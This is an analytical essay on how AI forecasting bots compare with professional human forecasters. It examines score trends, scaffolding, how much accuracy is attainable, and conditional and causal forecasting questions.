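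Forecasting skill doesn't follow general ability closely, however. GPT-5 came out four months after o3 but scored almost the same on Metaculus's leaderboard. In its spring 2026 survey of bot makers, Metaculus found only a weak correlation (+0.14) between the release date of a bot's main model and the bot's score, which could easily be due to chance. Several developers told Metaculus that newer models may not forecast better. This is weak evidence against the trend, because most of the bots probably ran models released within a few months of one another. The trend predicts a gain of only two or three points over that time, which differences in bot design could easily hide.

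The most direct test would be whether models released in 2026 score on the line, but the June leaderboard contained none. If the line holds, a record-setting model released in September 2026 should score about 28. A score in the low 20s would mean that forecasting had fallen behind general progress, and one in the low 30s would mean that it had sped up.

### What could slow the gains

Some of the past gain came from letting models reason for longer. On their standard settings, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 score 13.6, 13.7 and 13.7 on the Metaculus leaderboard, so by this measure OpenAI's models barely improved in the seven months from o3 to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 set its record of 16.1 on the high reasoning setting. A developer can switch to high reasoning only once, and further gains then have to come from better models or even more reasoning.

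More reasoning costs more, but cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle yet. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, it took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. He estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for a question costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A bot's forecast could cost a hundred times as much and still be cheaper than the humans'. It is less clear that spending more would help. In the spring survey, the correlation between a bot's cost per question and its score was +0.17, which was not significant. Averaging more runs of the same model also can't remove the errors the runs share.

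A more serious problem is that bots may have improved partly by getting better at finding other people's forecasts, as Good Judgment suspects of the top systems on ForecastBench. The Pros' forecasts are hidden in the Metaculus matches, but bots can look up similar questions on prediction markets, and those that did tended to score higher in spring. A bot that copies a market perfectly is only as accurate as the market. It can do a little better by combining several sources, but there is no obvious way for it to become much more accurate than the people it copies. If much of the gain since 2025 came from copying, progress should slow as bots reach the accuracy of the best public forecasts.

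Training models specifically to forecast requires questions with known answers, and the newest models have the fewest usable ones. Metaculus has hosted about 22,000 questions in 12 years, but the training data of a model released in 2026 may include the answers to most of those that have resolved. A fair test requires questions that resolved after the model's training data ends, and the main bot tournament produces only about 300 every four months. Automatically generated questions help. ForecastBench releases 13,000 a year, half of them from templates, although training on these might mostly teach a model to look up statistics and work out base rates. For long-range questions, developers also have to wait for the answers, which takes five years for a five-year forecast.

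Some of the bots' remaining faults also look hard to fix. In Telling the Future, de Neufville writes that bots sometimes apply probability incorrectly, trust their own reasoning too much or miss connections that other forecasters would make. But he doesn't think these faults are insurmountable, and he adds that humans have them too.

### What could speed them up

The recent data show signs of acceleration as well as slowing. Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, scores 12.3 on Metaculus's leaderboard on its high setting. Claude Opus 4.5 came out less than four months later and scores 19.5, a gain of about 2 points a month. Part of the gain may be luck, as Opus 4.5's spring results suggest, and the newer model was also allowed twice as much reasoning. General AI progress has sped up over a longer period. Epoch found that its index of that progress rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.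 A line fitted to forecasting scores from 2024 and 2025 would miss any further acceleration.

Gains from specialized training could also add to gains from better models. Mantic's training on resolved questions improved an open model by the equivalent of five to six months of progress, but nobody has published a test of it on a leading closed model. If OpenAI or Anthropic used it and got the same gain, the trend line would jump by about 5 points. Training each new model the same way would keep the line about 5 points higher, but the line would get steeper only if the training itself kept improving.

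Forecasting bots might improve faster than the models they run on if language models help to develop them. A developer can give a model a set of resolved questions and a scoring program, and let it test changes to the bot's code. The model can try many more versions than a person could. Metaculus asked about this method in the spring survey and found practically no relationship between using it and a bot's score (+0.04, from 40 bots). The method was new, and developers who used it may have been fitting their bots to chance outcomes in old questions. It is still the most plausible way for bots to improve faster than the models, so the result is worth checking again in later seasons.

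Others expect faster progress without giving a mechanism. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten predicted that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude would match top humans by the end of the year. To get from 19.5 to the Pros' 36 in that time, models on the simple prompt would have had to gain about 1.25 points a month since Claude Opus 4.5. That is near the top of the plausible range, though the prediction may have been about models that run their own searches, which probably forecast better than the same models on Metaculus's prompt. Dan Schwarz, who co-founded FutureSearch and sells AI forecasts, gave no date but says that even his company's superforecaster, Tom Liptay, "knows that these things are going to surpass him", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

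No argument on either side is strong enough to justify predicting a rate far from the past one. The index suggests that the models kept improving at the same pace, which favours a rate near 0.9. The flat scores on standard settings and the possibility of copying favour a somewhat lower rate. Acceleration is possible, but the clearest example is a single model whose score may be partly luck.

### Human forecasters who use AI

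The trend line holds the Pros' score constant, but the Pros can use language models too. De Neufville writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If this raised the Pros' score by 0.3 points a month, the gap would close at 0.6 points a month instead of 0.9, and models on the simple prompt would catch up in March 2028 instead of June 2027.

In an experiment with 991 participants, an assistant running GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. If the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench improved by the same proportion, it would fall by about 0.02. At the rate that Bastani and colleagues measured, AI systems would need about another 15 months to make up that difference.

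This probably overstates what elite forecasters would gain. GPT-4 Turbo belongs to the 2024 generation of models, which were far less accurate than superforecasters, and people who already research carefully have less to learn from such an assistant. But 2026 models are much better, so their users may gain more. There seems to be no newer controlled experiment on how much a skilled forecaster gains from a 2026 bot, or whether the human improves or worsens the bot's forecast.

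Arithmetic gives part of the answer for the simplest kind of teamwork, in which the Pros average their probability with the bots' in equal shares. Let d be the logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the Pros'. For binary questions, the average's lead over the Pros alone, in log score, is approximately

(mean of d) / 2 + (mean of d²) / 8

The first term is half the gap between the two teams. The second is always positive, because an average avoids the worst misses of both sides. Applied to all the question types together, which makes it rougher, the formula gives these results for the matches so far:

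| Season | Bots compared with Pros | Equal average compared with Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | about −7 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | about 0 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about +1 |

The Pros would have lost about 7 points in 2025 by averaging their forecasts equally with the bots'. By summer 2026 they would have gained about one point, assuming that the season had about 100 shared questions. The bots improve by that much in about a month, so averaging would not keep humans ahead for long. If bots one day lead the Pros by 20 points and the two sides disagree as much as they did in 2025, the bots will lose about 7 points by averaging equally with the humans. Giving the weaker side less weight would work better, but people would have to know that they were the weaker side and be willing to defer.

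This calculation leaves out other ways humans can use AI, such as finding data or checking a draft argument, which could help much more than averaging. But the Pros have been free to get better at this since 2024, and the bots still caught up, so human progress has not visibly slowed them so far. Between the average of the first four seasons and spring 2026, the bot team gained about 13 points on the Pros in 14 months, or 0.95 a month. That figure already accounts for any improvement in the Pros' own forecasting, because they answered the same questions in the same months.

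This could change if the best tools become widely available. A Pro who can see a leading bot's forecast could submit it unchanged, or alter it only with good reason. Such a forecaster would never be far behind the bots, and comparing humans with AI would then test whether a person can still improve on the bots' forecasts. De Neufville describes the open question similarly, as how much human supervision AI forecasting agents still need.

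### Whether better models still make better bots

The best bots combine a model with a scaffold, which adds about 8 points to their scores. If the scaffold keeps adding that much as models improve, the bots' scores will rise as fast as the models' scores. If it adds less because new models can already do what it does, the bots' scores will rise more slowly.

Scaffolding's contribution might last, because scaffolds became useful only once the models were good enough. Metaculus' *FutureEval* says that good scaffolding is worth nine months of progress "but only on top of the right model". A model that can't judge which of ten articles are reliable gains little from a program that fetches fifty. If this pattern continues, each new generation of models could make better use of searches and tools, and scaffolding's contribution might grow to more than 8 points.

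The case for absorption is that current models can already do some of what once required a scaffold. Early scaffolds told the model to consider several scenarios or to criticise its first answer, which current models can do without being told. The spring survey fits this explanation. The table shows how some features correlated with the bots' scores.

| Feature | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
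| Scraping web pages | +0.33 |
| OpenAI's web search | +0.27 |
| Researching sub-questions | +0.24 |
| Having the model criticise its own forecast | −0.07 |
| Scenario analysis | −0.10 |

Features that bring in outside information correlate positively with performance, while those that only direct the model's reasoning have almost no correlation with it. Developers who put more effort into research than into reasoning also tended to do better. None of these results is significant after correcting for the number of tests, so they are only leads for further study. The search features seem to help more, but OpenAI's web search comes with the model, and anyone can switch it on.

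Scaffolds would then keep an advantage mainly where they supply something the model's maker does not, such as paywalled data or a pool of models from competing companies, which a developer like OpenAI has little reason to build into its own product.

Whether bots will be well past the best humans by mid-2027 depends heavily on how much of the scaffold's work models come to do without it. If models improve by 0.9 points a month, a model on the simple prompt would score about 37 in July 2027, one point above the Pros. If scaffolds still add 8 points then, the best bots will lead the Pros by 9. If scaffolds add only 4 points because models do half of that work themselves, the lead will be 5. If scaffolds add nothing, the lead will be only 1 point, even though the models improved at the predicted rate.

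## How much room is left above the best humans

Those projected leads assume that there is still room to improve on the Pros. No forecaster can do better on average than the best probability the evidence supports. If the Pros' forecasts are already close to that probability, even a much better model would beat them by only a few points.

### The case that humans are near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), before the bots had caught up. They accept that machines can far outperform people in games like chess, where speed matters a lot, but they think few real-world tasks are like that. Many other tasks involve events that are partly random, which leaves an "irreducible error" that no amount of intelligence can remove, and they think human performance is already close to that limit. They name forecasting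 as an example and predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

The prediction covers only geopolitics, not share prices or the weather, and applies above all to teams of people with simple automated tools. It doesn't specify how large a lead would count as meaningful. A tie with the Pros is about what it would lead us to expect, so the 2026 results don't count against it. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) claims that events are already falsifying the prediction, because models have passed the median member of the public and are catching up with superforecasters. But only a clear lead over trained humans would refute the prediction.

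Scott Alexander's first reply, in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), was that humans didn't evolve to make accurate forecasts, so he sees no reason why human ability should have reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they don't think of human ability as a biological constant, because training and tools, including AI tools, raise it. They also said that the irreducible error can change, since better polls make elections easier to predict. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computation, so a well-trained team with simple tools can get almost all the accuracy that is possible.

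Alexander's point about evolution is weaker than it sounds. Evolution didn't select people for noughts and crosses either, yet most adults can play it perfectly because the game is simple. We need evidence to tell whether forecasting is more like noughts and crosses or chess. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models on two reasoning settings, and all eight did better on the higher one, which is a little evidence that more computation helps. But single models on the simple prompt were still well behind the Pros, so the extra reasoning may only have helped them catch up.

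### What an error costs

The log score shows how far from the best attainable probability the Pros would have to be for the trend to continue. Suppose that the best attainable probability is p and a forecaster says q. The forecaster's average loss, in Metaculus points, is

100 × [p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))]

If p is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, she loses 15.4 points when the event happens and gains 28.8 when it doesn't. The average loss is 0.7 × 15.4 − 0.3 × 28.8, or about 2.2 points. So a forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points on every such question loses less, on average, than the trend adds in two and a half months.

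A gain of 0.9 points a month adds up to 10.8 points in a year. For bots to lead the Pros by that much on questions where a forecast of 70% was attainable, the Pros would have to forecast about 47%.

| Best attainable probability | Forecast that loses 2.2 points on average | Forecast that loses 10.8 points on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 28% |
| 70% | 60% | 47% |
| 90% | 83% | 71% |
| 95% | 89% | 79% |

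The loss grows roughly with the square of the forecast's error, so removing the last few percentage points of error improves the score very little. Unless the Pros are often off by 15 to 25 percentage points, the bots' lead over them has to level off within a year of the bots catching up.

The errors could be concentrated in a few questions, though. If the Pros gave the best attainable probability on nine questions out of ten but said 26% on the tenth, where 95% was attainable, their average loss would be about 11 points. They do sometimes miss badly, as they did on China's youth unemployment rate in 2024, but one surprising outcome doesn't show that a high probability was attainable beforehand.

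Scores would also have a limit even if nothing were random. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that the Pros' Brier score is 0.13 better than that of someone who always says 50%, which makes it about 0.12. If the Pros are well calibrated, a forecaster who knew every answer in advance would beat them by only 33 to 40 points on binary questions, depending on how difficulty varies between questions. A year of improvement at the trend rate would close between a quarter and a third of that gap, so a straight line would reach perfect foresight about three to four years after bots match the Pros. Improvement has to slow before then, but how soon is disputed.

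### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't, and his Brier score is 0.24. Another forecaster says 70% for 50 of the events, 35 of which happen, and 10% for the other 50, 5 of which happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better Brier score of 0.15. Her forecasts average 62.5% for the events that happened and 25% for the rest, a gap of 37.5 percentage points.

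For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, this gap equals the share of the original error that her knowledge removes. Here, she cut the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15, a reduction of 37.5%.

The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much the Pros knew. In late 2024 they were well calibrated and their gap was 44 points, so their error was about 44% lower than that of someone who knew only how often the answer was Yes. The remaining 56% came from real randomness and from things the Pros could have known but didn't.

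Bots have little room to beat the Pros through better calibration, because a forecaster who is already calibrated can't gain by adjusting her probabilities. A big lead would have to come from better discrimination. How much room there is for that depends on the makeup of the 56%, and the Pros' own record isn't enough to determine it. If 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, the other 30% may have failed to happen by chance, or because of a fact that nobody on the team had found.

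### How knowing more changes the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty in a passage on risk, which *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. But if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more measurements probably won't help much, because the number mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is.

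Most forecasting questions involve some of each. A few weeks before an election, a better poll could uncover how people currently intend to vote, but it may be impossible for anyone to foresee a scandal that breaks in the last week.

The best attainable probability therefore depends on the forecaster's information. Suppose the Pros say 70% on a set of questions, and 70% of the events happen. A bot with more data can tell that half of the events have a 90% chance and the other half 50%. The bot would beat the Pros by about 10 points on average, equal to eleven months of progress at the trend rate, even though the Pros were perfectly calibrated. Such an information advantage is more plausible than ten professionals saying 47% when their evidence supported 70%.

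This would still be hard, because the bot would need to find information that moves the probability by 20 points, up or down, on a typical question that ten professionals had three days to research. That seems feasible when the answer is in a paywalled dataset or a document in a language none of the Pros can read, but much less likely when the outcome depends on a decision that a president hasn't made yet.

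*AI is Not Normal Technology* also argues that people can't tell how random the world is from where their own progress stops. Its example is predicting protein shapes, where human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The example does show that human progress can stop well short of the limit of what can be predicted. But a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so there was already an answer to find, which isn't true of next year's elections.

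Faster updating helps bots in the Metaculus Cup. But in the matches against the Pros, only the closing forecasts count, so a bot gains from its speed only if it has found something the Pros missed.

Numeric questions leave more room, because a forecaster can always draw a narrower curve if she knows more. Suppose the Pros' curve for Tesla's quarterly deliveries has a standard deviation of 10,000 vehicles, and a bot's has one of 8,000. If both curves are bell-shaped and well calibrated, the bot's average lead in log score is the logarithm of 10/8. That is 22 points, or 11 if Metaculus halves numeric scores, as it appears to. A forecaster can therefore gain as much as the trend adds in a year by making her standard deviation a fifth smaller. The bot team's small lead on numeric questions in spring 2026 fits this, though it could easily be chance.

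Metaculus says its benchmark can't saturate, because question writers can always make questions more niche, more precise or longer term. Harder questions should keep anyone from getting a perfect score, but they don't guarantee that better forecasters will stay ahead of good ones. If questions become harder because the events are more random, everyone's scores get worse and the gaps between them can disappear.

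### Evidence of room to improve

Metaculus has not reported how a combination of the Pros' and the bots' forecasts would have scored, which would be one of the most direct tests of how much room is left. The disagreement between the two teams gives a rough minimum, because they would have given the same probabilities if both had been at the limit on every question. By the approximation for equal averages, a forecast halfway between the two teams would have scored about 0.4 points above their average score in spring 2026 and about 1.3 points above it in the summer, if the summer had about 100 shared questions. This calculation leaves out errors that both teams made, which could be much larger.

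The two teams might also both be approaching the best attainable probabilities. The gap between them varied much less from question to question in spring 2026 than in mid-2025. That would happen if both were nearing this limit, but it would also happen if they were reading the same news and making the same mistakes. The variation also seems to have grown again in the summer, which is hard to explain if both teams had nearly reached the limit.

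On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' lead over the market was about 17% of the market's Brier score, and Cassi AI's lead was slightly larger in points. If these results hold up, the market prices were some way from the limit of accuracy, although many people assume that such prices already contain nearly all the available information. But neither lead was statistically significant after *The Copier Line* corrected for multiple tests. Some of the prices also came from play-money markets or the Metaculus crowd, and these may be easier to beat than real-money prices. In the *Financial Times* test that Good Judgment described, the AI system only matched the market.

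*The Copier Line* also shows how accuracy improves as an event gets closer. Over 3,175 questions, the market price had a Brier score of 0.0767 on the day forecasts were due, compared with 0.0843 ten days earlier, so ten days of news removed 9% of the error. If most of the change came on questions priced between 20% and 80%, it was worth about 1.5 to 2.5 points in log score. Some of that news described things that were already true ten days earlier, which a better researcher might have discovered, and the rest hadn't happened yet. The comparison doesn't separate the two, so it shows that the limit on accuracy rises as the event approaches, but not how much of the improvement a forecaster could have achieved ten days earlier.

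Some humans may already be well above the Pros. Samotsvety, a team of very experienced forecasters, would score about 50 on the Metaculus scale according to its own track record, compared with about 35 for the Pros. Alexander calls the track record "something of an advertisement", and a reviewer of his draft thought 40 was more realistic. Even at 40, Samotsvety would be about 5 points above the Pros. Bots would also have a higher score to beat, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction applies especially to teams.

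### The evidence from sports and films

Daniel Reeves thinks there is very little room above the best humans. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. "Prediction Without Markets", a study he coauthored, found that markets did only slightly better than polls and very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues. He therefore expects bots to become slightly better than the best humans in the next couple of years, but not significantly better.

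Alexander puts the markets' advantage at 3% for sports and 6% for films, measured by typical error size. He replies that leagues design sports to be unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In sports, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than always forecasting 50%, while the Pros' score on Metaculus questions was 0.13 better. So the Pros had already done far better than anyone would have thought possible from the sports results.

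Reeves and his coauthors had anticipated the objection about even matches. They repeated the football analysis on games between a winning team and a losing one. The best market again had only a small edge, with an error of 13.0 compared with 13.5 for a model that used only home advantage and the teams' records. This makes it less likely that evenly matched teams explain the whole result. But the study compared markets with simple models in 2010, and the best possible forecast could have been more accurate than either.

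Alexander has also used three analogies to estimate the ceiling. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, its ceiling would be 56 on the Metaculus scale. If it improves on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on earlier superforecasters, the ceiling would be 65. The third analogy is with chess, where the top humans could beat a computer with a one-pawn handicap in 1997 and now need about 2.4 pawns. If human forecasters are "three pawns" short of perfect, the ceiling would be 85.

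He warns that the numbers are partly guesses and that he used AI for some of the calculations. They also don't fit together well. If the Pros score 35 and perfect foresight would add 33 to 40 points on binary questions, the maximum on those questions is about 75, so 85 is impossible. A score of 65 would require knowing the answer in advance most of the time. Even 56 would require eliminating more than half of the Pros' remaining loss in log score. Numeric and multiple-choice questions could raise these maximums, but the kind of geopolitical questions Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind are often binary.

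His estimates of what AI could add to a prediction market are more modest. For events that happen and that the market prices at 50%, he thinks the three hypothetical AIs would forecast 54%, 56% and 62% on average, which would score 8, 11 and 22 points higher than the market. This range seems more plausible than his scores, and an improvement of that size would be useful to anyone who makes decisions based on such probabilities. But the lower half of the range equals only about a year of improvement at the trend's rate.

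The evidence suggests there is some room above the Pros, probably at least a few points. So far it neither establishes nor rules out a possible 10-point gain on binary geopolitical questions. A lead of that size looks much easier to reach on numeric questions.

### Which results would settle the question

Alexander wrote in July 2026 that within a year people would have a good idea whether AI forecasting levels off at the human level, and that the answer should be decisive after two years. He puts the chance that AI goes far beyond top humans at about 70%.

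If the bot team's score keeps rising by 0.9 points a month from its spring 2026 level, the team should lead the Pros by about 10 points in spring 2027 and 20 in spring 2028. A season of 100 questions is enough to detect a 10-point lead. If the bots kept a lead that large for two or three seasons on geopolitical questions, it would be very hard to argue that trained humans are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. If they were still within 2 or 3 points of the Pros in 2028, the trend would not have continued, and Alexander's 70% would look too high.

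Two years of tournaments won't settle the disagreement between Reeves, who expects a slight lead, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect no meaningful one. Detecting a 2-point lead reliably would take two to seven years at the current rate. A test limited to 30 geopolitical questions in one season could reliably detect only a lead of 9 points or more, even if the scores varied as little as they did in spring 2026.

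The result also depends on what tools the humans use. If the Pros consult the best bots and tie with them, Narayanan and Kapoor could count that as a success for their view, because they include tools in human ability. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes their view true almost by definition, since every improvement in AI then also counts as an improvement in humans. But their forecasting prediction mentions only simple automated tools, which hardly describes a frontier model that does the research and submits its own probability. A fair test would use the same questions to score Pros without bots, bots alone, and Pros who can see the bots' forecasts.

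A plateau would be harder to interpret than a large lead. Bots could stop improving because they mostly copy public forecasts, or because developers run out of resolved questions to train on, even if better forecasts were still possible. A plateau would be stronger evidence of irreducible error if several different kinds of bots levelled off at the same score, and if neither better data nor combining their forecasts with the Pros' improved it.

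Alexander thinks a plateau at the human level would make it more likely that Narayanan and Kapoor are also right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. Reeves disagrees because he sees forecasting as an unusual case in which luck limits everyone. He compares this inference to testing AI on Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, and concluding from a tie that AI will never be much better than people at anything else.

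## Long-range, conditional and causal questions

Even if bots clearly beat the Pros, they would have done so on only one kind of question. Tournament questions mostly cover the next few weeks or months, because the organisers need answers soon after the season ends. The Metaculus Cup, for example, has a four-month horizon, as the Hindustan Times notes. Questions in the competition that produced the superforecasters also covered only the next few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). But governments and companies often want to know what will happen in ten years, or what effect a decision would have.

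Results don't always carry over even between ordinary questions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models news articles made them more accurate in some subjects and less accurate in others, where they put too much weight on rumours or the latest events. Hatch says nobody has yet tested AI directly against his company's Superforecasters on what he considers the hard cases, such as geopolitics, policy and emerging technology. The Metaculus matches include geopolitics, but they use different professionals and questions with short deadlines.

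### Forecasts years ahead

The best-known finding about forecasting further ahead concerns people and involved no AI. According to the Hindustan Times, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. This doesn't imply that superforecasters can forecast five years ahead as well as others can forecast one year ahead.

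In September 2026 the same newspaper reported, citing Mantic forecaster Yann Riviere, that human judgment still has an edge on questions that span years. Riviere treats his firm's AI as another professional forecaster, so he is well placed to see its mistakes, and Mantic would gain more from the opposite claim. But this is one person's opinion, given without scores to support it, and the article adds that good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

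A little evidence points the other way. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that several models on the live benchmark Prophet Arena were more accurate than the market price well before an event, but the market overtook them as the event approached. However, the study groups forecasts into periods as short as three hours, so its long horizons are much shorter than years.

Long-range forecasts can't be properly tested until their questions resolve. ForecastBench asks about dates up to ten years away, but Good Judgment points out that mostly the shortest-range questions have resolved so far. The superforecasters' dataset questions from July 2024 have each produced fewer than five of eight possible results, and the ten-year results will arrive in 2034. A five-year test started with the best bots of late 2026 would produce results at the end of 2031, long after developers had replaced those bots.

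Long-range questions also provide less evidence each, because one war or recession can decide dozens of them. If the gaps between two forecasters' scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred questions are worth about nine.

Backtests could avoid the wait for questions to resolve if the outcomes weren't already in the models' training data. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and having it forecast them. A model trained only on old text might make this possible, but it would have much less training data than current models, so a poor result would be hard to interpret.

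The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a simulated world instead. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. A model reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60, then forecasts outcomes such as how many cities a civilization will have 30 to 210 turns later. The researchers run the game to get the answers.

Nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 on yes-or-no questions 30 turns ahead. This worsened to 0.287 at 150 turns and was 0.264 at 210. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the models did at both longer ranges. They had almost no trouble answering questions about the report itself, which suggests that they understood it but were too confident in their forecasts. In a related analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, the forecasts included a treasury level that a civilization had an estimated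 10% chance of falling below. At the longest ranges, about half the treasuries ended up below that level.

The simulation also gives a hint about whether short-range rankings hold at longer ranges. Across 30 models, scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions had a correlation of 0.63 with scores for forecasts 30 turns ahead in the game, but only 0.17 at 150 turns. The correlation was 0.48 at 210 turns, so some of the drop was probably noise.

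These results don't show whether people would do better. In a pilot with ten people and 24 numeric questions, the pooled human forecast had an error of 0.154, compared with 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly over the options. The pilot was too small for a fair comparison, and its questions differed too much from the models' questions. The game also has fixed rules and computer-controlled players, which are probably easier to predict than real governments.

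People already use bots for long-range questions. *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a livestream in which Hanania and Metaculus's director of product asked the site's Autocast tool whether AI would kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Astral Codex Ten sought the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040 and got 7% from FutureSearch's system, 8.8% from Preseen's and 5 to 10% from a human superforecaster. Their agreement makes it less likely that one of them made a silly mistake, but all three could be wrong for the same reason.

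### Conditional forecasts

In a conditional question, forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Metaculus poses these questions in pairs. *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B’) With New Conditional Pairs* gives an example in which forecasters estimate how likely Alphabet's market value is to fall below $1 trillion if Bing's market share is above 5% in March 2024, and how likely if Bing's share is not above 5%.

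The answers have to fit together. Suppose that Bing has a 20% chance of passing 5%, and that Alphabet has a 10% chance of the fall if Bing does and a 3.75% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of the fall must then be

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 3.75% = 5%

You can check a bot's answers for this kind of consistency immediately, though consistent answers can still be wrong. Checking their accuracy takes longer because only one question in each pair can be scored. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, it takes about 1,000 conditional questions to get 100 that can be scored.

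After talking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, Astral Codex Ten reported that models had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test the institute ran "about a year ago", probably in 2025. The essay doesn't name the models or give their scores, and the institute does not appear to have published the test.

The models seemed to misunderstand the concept. They might, for example, give the chance that both events happen, which is 2% in the Alphabet example, instead of the conditional probability, which is 10%. The researchers expected models to improve gradually, not to jump suddenly once they grasped the idea. They thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person. The size of the gap is unknown, but the institute is working on a benchmark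 that should measure it better within a few months. The bots have improved a lot on ordinary questions since the test.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) offers a hint that models had trouble with conditional reasoning. In one of its experiments, the only prompt that made forecasts significantly less accurate was written by a superforecaster and based on conditional odds. This is only indirect evidence about conditional questions, because the experiment measured the prompt's effect on ordinary forecasts.

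### Why a correct conditional forecast can mislead

Someone deciding on a policy usually wants to know what the policy would cause, and even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer that. Astral Codex Ten's example is a voter who wants to know whether Democratic policies hurt the economy, and asks how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. A weak economy in 2026 could both help the Democrats win and continue into 2027. With invented numbers:

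| Economy in 2026 | Chance | Democrats win | Bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 50% | 40% | 20% |

In this example the election has no effect on the economy, but two thirds of Democratic wins come in a weak economy, compared with a quarter of Republican wins. The correct conditional forecasts are therefore a 47% chance of a bad economy if the Democrats win and 30% if the Republicans do. A voter would be wrong to attribute any of the 17-point difference to Democratic policies.

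The solution is to forecast each row separately and then weight the rows by how common they are, not by how often each party wins in them:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

The result is 40% for either party, so the effect is zero. The institute's researchers pointed out that an AI could do this with many more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for a bot. The method works only if the list includes every important factor that affects both the election and the economy. It also relies on conditional forecasts, which models may still be bad at.

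At least one company already does something similar, according to Astral Codex Ten, but nobody has studied how well it works. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use a separate function when the condition is something they control, such as how much to fund a project. That is the right distinction, but the guide is the company's own product documentation and doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

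Causal forecasts are hard to score because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Randomised trials answer some causal questions, but nobody can randomise an election result. In the strategy game Freeciv, researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. Lee and colleagues did this by switching a civilization's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. Telling a model about the change made its forecasts for the altered game more accurate on average, for all nine models and both changes.

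So the models could make some use of the information. But in a separate check with Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score was 0.169 for ordinary forecasts, 0.165 when the prompt contained an "if" clause that changed nothing, and 0.360 when the condition was the switch to a republic. The model evidently reacted to the condition and not just the wording, but 0.360 is much worse than the score from always forecasting 50%. Lee and colleagues describe these experiments as demonstrations, and no humans took part.

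### A 1% chance of a treaty

Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The forecasts were unwelcome because his movement is spending a lot of money to bring about such a treaty. He decided that AI forecasters probably aren't good at this kind of question, but admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time their forecasts conflicted with his worldview.

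He has some grounds for doubt. AI experts have outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI, and both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. But this doesn't show that 1% is too low for the treaty, because faster AI progress could either frighten the two governments into an agreement or make them race harder.

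We would learn very little by waiting to see whether the treaty happens. If you started out thinking a 1% forecast and a 10% forecast were equally likely to be right, and there was no treaty, you should then favour the 1% forecast by only 52 to 48. The question also needs a deadline, which the essay doesn't give.

A better check would be to collect many events that the same system gave about a 1% chance and count how many happened. Distinguishing a true rate of 1% from 10% would take about 30 independent questions, and distinguishing 1% from 2.2% would take roughly 700. The questions would have to resemble the treaty question, because a bot can be right to give a 1% chance that a government will fall next week and still be bad at judging unprecedented agreements years away.

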